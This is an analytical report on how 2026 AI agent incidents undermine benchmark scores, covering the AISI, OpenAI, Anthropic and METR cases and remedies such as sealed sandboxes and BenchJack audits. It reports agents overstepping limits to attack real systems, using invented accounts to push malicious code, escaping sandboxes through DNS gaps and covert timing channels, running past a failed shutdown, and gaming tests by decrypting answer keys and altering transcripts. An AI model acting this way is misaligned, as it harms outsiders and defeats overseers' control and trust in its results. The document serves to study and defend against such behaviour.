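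Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, according to press reports that AISI's page confirms. AISI counted 19 actions between July 25 and 28, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a matching figure of nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs, and the other five models had no such cases in the remaining 44.

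Most of the actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub and apparently mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of its task. It proposed a malicious change to the project's code and invented people to vouch for it. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report (reproduced in Willison, 2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting praise from a second account, so that the praise would look independent.

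A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. However, the agent came close to causing harm when a member of the public ran the suspicious code in an isolated environment and the agent briefly gained access to it. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. As at OpenAI, an open connection let runs that were meant to be separate affect each other.

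AISI noticed the activity only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. No agent had tried to break out of the sandbox that protected AISI's own systems, so an alarm on that boundary would not have gone off.

A faulty or impossible task contributed to most of the incidents so far. AISI also found errors in its prompts, which in some runs led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the challenge's scope to solve it. But AISI adds that the agent sometimes acted in the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Fixing broken tasks would therefore remove only one cause of the behaviour.

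Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no security filters. This set-up made the attacks possible, but it does not explain why the other 112 runs included no such action, or why one model accounted for nearly all the cases.

### Did the infrastructure fail, or the model?

Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the infrastructure was to blame. It explains that its engineers had picked a company name they believed to be fictional, and that their checks had missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the target's address inside the simulated network, but in a handful of runs the models went after the real domain instead. That site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could have broken into it. Irregular concludes that the incident shows nothing particularly notable about any specific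 model.

That is convincing about hacking skill, but it does not address what the models did once they had evidence that their target was real. Gemini and Opus 4.7 both encountered a real company that shared a fictional target's name. Gemini stopped, while Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. The name clash also can't explain the PyPI package. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

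Responsibility for the open connection is unclear. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic wrote in July of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If so, they had no shared specification of the environment that the scores were supposed to reflect.

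Anthropic at first largely agreed with Irregular. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, citing biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could cause harm). It acknowledged that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied on what Claude said it believed. The resampling results also gave Anthropic less reason for optimism about the newest model.

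Not all press coverage reflected this change. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September assessment but still blamed the test environment, because no model had decided to break out. That explanation is true of how the models reached the internet, but it leaves out what they did there, which was the subject of Anthropic's revised judgement.

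The September reading has better support. The resampling experiments kept the situation largely the same, changed only what the model read, and showed that Mythos 5 continued even when it acknowledged that the target might be real. AISI deliberately connected its tests to the internet, and Mythos 5 still overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. Five other models never did, though the comparison is rough because some prompts were faulty and some agents reused others' accounts.

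Anthropic also found that training may have contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It released the version trained without those tasks, which its employees found more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks showed less biased reasoning. Admitting the mistake goes against Anthropic's interest, unlike the July explanation, which suited the company.

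The infrastructure still matters. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If only the infrastructure failed, the test run is a spoiled measurement, and the designer discards the result, closes the connection, checks invented names against real domains before each use, and runs the test again. If the model's conduct also failed, the run is evidence about what the agent does when it gets stuck, and discarding it loses that evidence. Closing the connection would prevent the harm but not remove the tendency, which would go unseen unless the designer also recorded the agent's attempts to leave.

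Stating the scope in the prompt is an easy precaution under either explanation, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But it changes what the test measures, because an agent that stays in bounds after a clear instruction has shown that it follows the instruction and may still lack the judgement to stop without one. The reminders to Mythos 5 lost their effect over time, which suggests that a single line at the start of a 30-hour run may not be enough.

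Newer models have done better in simulated versions of these incidents. Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Why these counts are not rates for ordinary use

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is about 8%, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. The gap is largely due to what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted unauthorised entry into outside systems, while AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts. Anthropic's total also includes every run that could have had internet access, however easy the task, while AISI's comes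 from a single difficult evaluation.

Many of the events are also not independent. Four of Anthropic's seven runs attacked the same company after the same confusion over its name, and most of AISI's 19 actions came from one agent's campaign. Anthropic's first search missed a case, so such counts are minimums.

The risk should be lower in ordinary use, because in all these tests the agents had instructions to attack something and the filters that ship with public models were off. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its publicly available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. These judgements are reasonable, but estimating a rate would also require knowing how often people give agents impossible tasks or unclear authority,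 which Anthropic says it does not know.

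## Why does a score lose its meaning when an agent can widen its own access?

Many of the agents in these incidents finished a run with access that nobody had granted them at the start. The formula for a benchmark score doesn't account for this change because it treats the permissions P as a constant. Letting P vary shows where the score loses its meaning, and why this can happen even when no agent breaks a rule.

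### Permissions that depend on actions

Number the steps of a run t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. P₀ is the set of permissions that the designers grant, and aₜ is the agent's action at step t. Then

Pₜ₊₁ = f(Pₜ, aₜ)

The function f describes how each action changes what the agent can do next. In a fixed environment, f returns P₀ whatever the agent does. If the agent instead finds a working password and uses it at step 41 to log in to another machine, P₄₂ includes that machine. The score is still an expected grade, but it now depends on f as well:

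S(A) = 𝔼[ G(x, τ) ], with x drawn from T and τ drawn from Run(A, x; E, P₀, f)

This extension is meant as an explanation and is not a published result. Designers can state P₀ because they chose it, but they can't fully state f because it includes flaws they don't know about. For example, an accurate list of permissions for OpenAI's sandboxes would have included installing packages through Artifactory, but not the internet access that agents gained through it.

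*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's access rules as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists rights, such as reading or writing. Commands check whether certain rights are present and then change the table, for example when the owner of a file lets another program read it. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A leak can be harmless, since any useful system lets users share access. The question is whether some sequence of commands could leak a right that should not spread.

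Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a right can leak. They constructed a table whose commands imitate an arbitrary computer program, so that a right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether that will happen.

It may still be possible to verify a particular sandbox. The paper gives an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change, though it describes such systems as too simple to be interesting. Even then, a proof would cover only the rules in the model, and several of the 2026 agents got out through software flaws that nobody had written down as rules.

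### The same task in different environments

Two runs of the same task can start with the same P₀ and become different tests when an agent widens its access. For example, one agent might repair a program inside a closed folder while another reaches the internet and reads someone else's fix. The average of their scores does not describe performance in either environment.

A difference in setup can move scores even when every agent behaves well, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents on eight business tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier, under two conditions. The agents worked either in the full records of a simulated company or in a smaller environment built around the task. Both conditions used the same 72 grading criteria.

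| Agent | Full company | Environment built around the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% |

Most of the difference came from how often the agents found the evidence. In the full company, they missed a criterion 175 times because they never reached the evidence, compared with 63 times in the smaller environment. The ranking stayed the same because each ranking compared all three agents in the same environment. Comparing one agent's score in one environment with another agent's score in the other could put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Grok 4.6, and agents that widen their own access can create the same kind of mismatch.

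*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that scores are comparable only when evaluators fix and disclose the operating system image, the application versions and the scaffold. These details are necessary, but they describe the environment only at the start of a run. The paper also calls for released environments to replay identically, which becomes impossible once an agent has reached a live outside system that keeps changing.

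### A grade that the agent can influence

An agent that gains new access may be able to reach the tests, the transcript or whatever else the grader relies on. NIST, the US government's standards institute, noted in late 2025 that METR had seen models modify tests and scoring code, often successfully. Read access alone can also undermine a score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real codebases, agents searched the project's version history and found information from after the date of the bug.

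*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general condition called protocol validity: a score supports a claim about a capability only if the test keeps that capability necessary for success. The paper separates scoring, which assigns credit, from verification, which supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in the relevant way.

A score can lose its meaning even when the agent breaks no rules. In one audited task, an agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The task itself pointed to a publicly documented optimal network with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that network and received full marks, and the transcript shows no independent search. Copying a published solution may be sensible, but full marks for doing so are not evidence that the agent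 could have discovered one.

Shao and colleagues distinguish between shortcuts that exist, shortcuts that an agent uses, and shortcuts that earn it undeserved credit. A hidden file does not distort the score if it has no effect on what the agent submits. Where a comparison was available, they subtracted the score without the shortcut from the score with it, and found inflation of 0.45 to 1.00. In those cases a shortcut had already raised the score, so the figures are a poor guide to the average benchmark. They audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67% of the transcripts from one, Frontier Science, and in 67% of the tasks from another, AutoLab.

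Shortcuts are harder to catch when an agent can expand its own permissions. Inspecting the sandbox before a run can reveal an answer file that the designers left there, but not a shortcut that the agent opens at step 500. If the agent can also alter its transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did on a small scale, neither the score nor the transcript used to check it is reliable.

### What 80% would measure

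Suppose an agent attempts 100 repair tasks. It repairs 60 programs as the designers intended. On another 20 tasks, it breaks into a server outside the sandbox and copies the expected answers. It fails the remaining 20. The grader records 80 passes, so the evaluator reports 80% with a standard error of 4 points.

| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | All passes, out of 100 tasks | How often the agent passes by any route, given this sandbox's weaknesses |
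| 60% | Intended passes, out of 100 tasks | How often the agent did the work that the benchmark was meant to test |
| 75% | Intended passes, out of the 80 tasks without outside access | Repair skill, but only if the 20 discarded tasks were no harder than the rest |
| 20% | Passes by outside access, out of 100 tasks | How often the agent tried to get out, succeeded and gained a pass from it |

None of these is the fixed-environment score, which is what the agent would have scored if it had been unable to leave the sandbox. It might then have repaired some of those 20 programs itself, so this score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The standard error doesn't include this uncertainty because it measures only chance variation.

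The 20 passes still show that the agent could find and use a way out of this sandbox. It may have escaped more than 20 times, since it could also have got out during tasks it went on to fail. But the 20% does not carry over to another sandbox with different weaknesses. It also depends on both the agent's skill and its willingness to escape, since an equally skilled agent that stayed within its scope would have no such passes.

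METR faced this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

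METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same recorded runs of the same model.

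The treatment of cheating attempts matters so much here because the longest tasks largely determine a time horizon, and discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of these tasks. OpenAI's agents on the message board likewise came mostly from the tasks that no model had solved. If agents look for another way in mainly when a task is hard, the affected results will mostly be on the tasks that best separate strong models from weaker ones. METR concluded that none of its three figures was a robust measurement.

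### BrowseComp, where the correction was small

BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, shows the same problem on a much smaller scale. It has 1,266 questions, and agents need internet access to answer them. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it with several agents working together, and later found that 11 of the model's correct answers came from the benchmark's own materials. Nine of those answers had simply leaked onto the web. For the other two, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

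The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that after hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that such a specific question must come from a test. It went through known benchmarks one at a time, identified BrowseComp and found the decryption key in publicly available code. It then decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions. In one of the two cases it checked the answer with an ordinary search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. The model tried the same approach on 16 more questions but ran into technical obstacles. On four questions, it switched entirely from looking for the answer to looking for the benchmark and never gave a usable reply.

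The nine leaks required no new access, because anyone with a web browser could read those pages. Decrypting the key expanded the model's permissions modestly, since it let the model read something it couldn't read at the start. The model had no instructions limiting its searches, so Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as an alignment failure. That judgement is fair, but an answer taken from the key still doesn't measure the ability to find obscure facts. NIST makes the general point that a measurement's validity depends on what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model intended or understood.

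Anthropic's correction shows how to narrow the range between 60% and 80% in the invented case. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, revised on March 6, eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have given about 85.9%, which would have been too low.

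The share of flagged answers that are still correct after such a rerun varies between models. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only five were correct the second time. Deducting the same fraction of flagged answers from every model's score would therefore treat the two models unequally, though 11 questions are too few to show how large the difference is. For Opus 4.6's best single-agent result, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, so the two corrections are not strictly comparable.

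The correction was small because few answers were affected and each run was largely isolated from the others. One run had decrypted the whole answer key. If it could have passed the key to other runs, every later answer would have been in doubt.

### When runs influence each other

The usual standard error is wrong if agents exchange advice, as about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents did. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to resemble each other. They calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. For n runs in which every pair has the same correlation r, it is

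n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 runs and r = 0.05, the correlation is too weak to notice when comparing two runs. But the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. For a score of 70%, the standard error rises from 1.4 points to about 10. Increasing the number of runs to 10,000 would still leave the effective sample size at about 20, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here.

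A small effective sample especially weakens safety claims. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many harmless results an evaluator needs before drawing a conclusion. If a model produces harmful output in 1% of trials, it takes 299 independent trials to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. With 20 independent trials, that chance is about 82%. An evaluator with 1,000 clean but correlated runs may therefore have far less reassurance than 1,000 independent runs would provide. This comparison is rough because the effective sample size strictly applies to the precision of an average, not to the chance of seeing no harm.

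Assuming an equal correlation between all pairs is also a simplification. Most of OpenAI's agents never joined the message board, so the dependence was concentrated in one group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for benchmark questions that come in related groups. The method estimates the correlation within each group from the data, but it requires the groups to be independent of each other. If all the runs share one message board, there is only one group. Deviations from a single overall average always cancel out, so the formula then gives a standard error of about zero, which is wrong.

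Neither method corrects for bias. If agents share a shortcut that works, the average score rises, and a wider error bar does not correct the inflated figure. Sharing can also lower the average. For example, several of OpenAI's agents wrecked their own sandboxes to gather information for the others.

### What a low score no longer rules out

Evaluators often use a low score to argue that a model can't do something dangerous. If the permissions can change, a low score under P₀ measures only part of what the model can do. The relevant limit is its best performance under any set of permissions it could reach from P₀. An agent might score 5% at breaking into a well-defended server and still be able to find the administrator's password on a neighbouring machine. In the ExploitGym runs, an agent could fail its assigned task and still help break into Hugging Face.

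A sceptic could answer that a low score was never a strict limit, because better prompts or tools can always bring out more skill. Kaur makes this point about harm rates, which depend on the testing procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model. A test in which no harm occurs provides almost no evidence of what the model could do under a different procedure.

The objection is correct, but access that the agent gains for itself adds a difficulty. Evaluators can reduce the usual gap by giving the agent better tools and more time, but they cannot account for openings in a customer's network that they have never seen. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a normal run can leave excessive access unused, so a clean transcript does not show that the boundary was sound. A low score is still useful evidence about places where the agent will have no more access than it had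 in the test, provided the boundary there holds.

### Harm to people outside the test

Once an agent can reach real systems, each run carries some risk for people who never agreed to take part, and the risk adds up. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider, running a 1,000-task benchmark ten times would carry a 63% chance of at least one harmful event, assuming the runs were independent.

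More runs make a score more precise but add to this risk. Long budgets and disabled safeguards can also add to it, so the most informative capability test may also be the most dangerous to run.

The harm can also distort the measurement. If evaluators halt an experiment to protect outsiders, the agents still working receive no final grade. Those agents are likely to be the most persistent, so the completed runs are no longer a fair sample.

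### Has the agent only shown more capability?

Some people see little to worry about when an agent gets around a test. They think it has solved a harder problem than the one the test's designers set, so a high score, if anything, understates its ability. Working out which benchmark a question came from and decrypting its answer key does take skill. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should count that skill, because a company under attack cares whether the intruder gets in, not whether it used the bug a test assigned.

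The reply is weaker as a defence of the score. A repair benchmark is supposed to predict how well an agent repairs software, and a customer's broken program doesn't come with an answer key. NIST reports that when the company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance on those benchmarks fell by about 15%, so that part of the score depended on the answers being available there.

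Shortcuts don't always require much skill either, as the published sorting network shows. The agent with the higher score may just be less restrained. Suppose one agent repairs 70 programs out of 100 and stays within its scope, while another repairs 60 and copies the answers to 20 more. The benchmark ranks the second agent higher, so a customer who chooses by score gets the worse repairer. NIST objects to loopholes partly because they penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

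Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, where no pass can reflect a real solution. NIST reports that the more capable models generally cheated more on them. This is some evidence that cheating goes along with ability, so shortcuts may exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models.

If METR had counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, the model's estimated time horizon would have been more than 270 hours. METR instead relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

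## Can a benchmark be built so that its environment stays fixed?

The conservative response to these problems is to keep the fixed-environment benchmark and make it secure. If an agent can't reach the grader, the answers, other runs or the open internet, its permissions stay as the designers set them and its score can be interpreted as before. Much of the work is ordinary software security, which benchmark designers have often neglected. It is harder to build a sandbox that can contain agents that are good at finding software flaws.

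### Eight recurring design faults

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight types of design fault. They used these to write the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before releasing a benchmark. The table pairs each fault with one of the checks.

| Fault | What the designers got wrong | One check |
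|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | Run the grading code outside the agent's sandbox |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can read the reference answers | Keep the answers out of the agent's file system |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text that the agent controls | Treat the submission as data and check its format |
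| Prompt injection of an AI judge | The judge may take the agent's text for instructions | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check the verdict against fixed rules |
| Weak text matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the expected words | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader tests for something easier than the task | Run an agent that submits nothing, and investigate any task it passes |
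| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have written | Confirm that nobody has altered the grading scripts |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | Grant only what each task needs |

The checklist covers the grader thoroughly, but none of its 30 questions covers whether one run can leave something behind for another to find, which is how the trouble at OpenAI began. The checklist also advises designers to limit internet access to the hosts that a task needs. OpenAI had done roughly that, but its agents got out through the package service that their tasks needed.

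### Auditing a benchmark by attacking it

Answering 30 questions by hand for every new benchmark and every revision takes a lot of work, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. The agent first reads the benchmark's code, lists the tasks and marks each point where the grader handles something that a tested agent could control. It then searches for the eight types of fault, with help from conventional code-scanning tools, and records where each fault is and which tasks it affects. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks, and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The program may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

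The last stage makes the findings easy to check, because a high score earned without doing any work proves that something is wrong, whereas a suspected flaw may be harmless.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks, with about 8,600 tasks in total. Its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks and below 90% on the tenth, a mixed collection called AgentBench. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to compromise the whole benchmark. Isolation failure and trust in untrusted output were each a main cause in four of the ten benchmarks.

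These results show what a deliberately dishonest agent could score, not how far published scores are inflated, although some clearly are. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues note that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers (about 20 points) by copying fixes from the projects' version histories.

BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. A second coding agent patches the flaws, and BenchJack attacks the patched version. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Up to three rounds of patches cut the share on those four from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still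 highly hackable after the first round. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' original architecture. If a benchmark runs the agent and the grader in the same process, for example, a patch cannot separate them, and the designers have to rebuild the benchmark.

The fall to under 10% is encouraging, but it comes from four benchmarks selected because the first patch had worked. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The attacker and the defender both ran on Claude Code, so a flaw that one missed may well have escaped the other. The hack rate also doesn't measure whether a patched grader still accepts honest work, since a grader that failed every submission would have a hack rate of zero.

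### Repairs to CVE-Bench

Such repairs can change the scores of ordinary agents, as happened with CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang write in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o, a weak model by current standards, kept passing a fairly complex task. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server, and the agent had done so directly. The new version accepts traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

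The other main fault affected nine tasks. The grader searched the database's log for a particular command, which could appear there without running. Agents must now extract specified data from the database, and their success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues do not say whether these figures are relative or in percentage points. A success rate of 50% would fall to about 34% if the 32.5% is relative, and to 17.5% if it is in points. "Up to" means that the figure is for the agent that lost most. On either reading, the repair is a good model for other designers because it checks for the result that an attack is meant to produce, instead of a sign that usually accompanies an attack.

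### Graders that reject correct work

A stricter grader can create the opposite error, rejecting work that is acceptable. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. In 16 of them the agent had completed the task, and in another seven the task was broken. Together these are 15.3% of the failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The grader had rejected acceptable work in five of the 23 WebArena cases, while no errors were detected in the 24 WorkArena cases.

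Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and its 40 failures contain errors at the average rates. Then about four of the failures were really successes, and about two were tasks that nobody could have completed. The corrected score is 64 out of 98, or about 65%. This correction can only raise the score, because the audit did not look for undeserved passes.

WebArena and OSWorld appear in both studies. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on them without doing the tasks, and the audit found that the benchmarks had also failed agents that completed tasks correctly. A designer who patches a grader therefore needs to rerun known correct solutions as well as known exploits.

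The paper recommends that designers first declare what the agent may look up. If a benchmark runs copies of websites on its own servers, designers can block outside sources entirely. If it uses the live web, where looking things up is part of the skill being tested, they should date the tasks and the reference answers. BrowseComp, whose answer key Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted, uses the live web.

The grader should then test exactly what the task states. It should accept any result that meets the request, even if the agent reached it in an unexpected way, and check any conditions the request places on the steps.

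Finally, evaluators should determine whether the agent, the grader or the task caused each failure before they classify the agent's mistakes. In the 122 genuine failures, poor planning and failure to check results were more common than mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, such as clicking the wrong control. This diagnosis is hard to automate. Two AI judges disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of the 150 cases, and human reviewers had to settle them. To detect permission expansion, evaluators would have to examine passes too, since an agent that breaks out of its environment and copies the answer does not appear among the failures.

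### Can a sandbox hold a capable agent?

All these repairs assume that the agent stays in its sandbox. The sandbox is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that this "won't work." The post quotes a tester who found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped often enough to remove all doubt. An off-the-shelf virtual machine gives the agent too much software to attack, and even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds more.

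A defender of sandboxes could reply that these were poor sandboxes. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) partly supports this reply. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in the operating system unpatched. Routine maintenance would have fixed that flaw. But the agents had first reached the internet through a chain of previously unknown flaws in the package service, which routine maintenance would not have fixed.

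Green also raises a problem that better individual sandboxes would not solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green sees the two halves of a computer worm in the agents' notes to each other: a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. Email or shared documents could carry such messages between people's personal agents. Testing one sandbox at a time would not detect this kind of spread, so a benchmark designer has to isolate the whole set of runs, including every service they share.

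Even a flawless sandbox enforces permissions, not the scope of the task. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym reservation agent whose limits covered which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. An unlocked folder of old solutions creates the same problem in a benchmark.

### How OpenAI rebuilt its test environment

OpenAI has made the most detailed public attempt to fix its infrastructure. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the new requirements. Code written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI designed the network controls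 so that breaking one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and began using its own models to attack the boundaries. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and OpenAI acknowledges that the changes have come at great cost and delayed its research.

About a month later, the environment failed again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work, and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that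 the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it would no longer give frontier models live internet access during training. The models instead search and browse a stored version of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the stronger containment covers evaluation as well as training. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier.

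OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models combined several flaws to escape from a hardened virtual machine and run code on the host computer. Agents in supposedly isolated tasks could still communicate, because one could change how quickly a shared part of the processor responded and another could measure the delay. When OpenAI began to monitor that channel, the agents switched to shared storage. OpenAI found these flaws through deliberate testing, which is a good argument for testing continually. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so there is reason not to regard the environment as sealed.

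OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a new central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a breach and decide to act. In September, monitoring took up to 15 minutes to detect the breach. Under the August rules, staff had up to 30 minutes to dismiss an urgent alert before they were expected to pause the activity. The damage an agent can do therefore still depends mostly on how quickly a person or program decides to stop it.

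OpenAI wants to require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, before any frontier training run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Any claim that a test environment will stay fixed will also be hard to support that rigorously.

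### What a sealed environment costs

For many tests, a sealed environment is still the right choice. An agent that repairs a program or operates a copy of a website does not need the live internet. If the designers also keep the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach and isolate each run from the others, its score can be compared with other agents' scores. Any breach is then an engineering fault that the designers can fix before repeating the test.

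A stored web extends this to some research tasks. Every agent can search the same pages, and evaluators can remove known copies of the answers. But stored pages do not change, and agents cannot use them to make bookings. OpenAI built its stored web because models that never practise such tasks would be unprepared for later work. A smaller environment can also make a test easier, as it did for all three agents in *WorkWorlds*.

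Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in remarks to Fortune quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026) that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them. He was not sure that the safety benefit justified one company taking on that burden alone. OpenAI's policy appears to be narrower, since it cuts off the models but not the researchers. Isolation is also much less of a burden for a benchmark that runs on a few machines than for a data centre.

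The timing of audits is a more serious weakness. An agent needs to find only one important flaw that the designers missed, and the agent under test is often more capable than any model available when they audited the benchmark. OpenAI can reduce this gap by attacking its environment with unreleased models. A university team that publishes a benchmark usually can't, so it would have to repeat the audit whenever a much stronger model comes out.

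Even if the boundary holds, the score doesn't show what the agent would have done if the boundary had failed. One agent might work on the task for ten hours while another spends nine of them looking for a way out, and both could score 70%. A customer whose own network has weaknesses has good reason to prefer the first agent.

### Impossible tasks

Designers can remove one common reason for agents to look for a way out by removing impossible tasks. Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were tasks no model had solved. Impossible tasks also appear in benchmarks unrelated to security. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

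Designers should find and remove impossible tasks, except any they include deliberately. The best check is a reference solution that passes the grader in the agent's environment with the agent's permissions. This check would have caught the OSWorld task. Designers should repeat it whenever they patch the grader or close a connection, because either change can make a solvable task impossible. If no model has solved a task, a person should examine it before anyone gives agents days to work on it.

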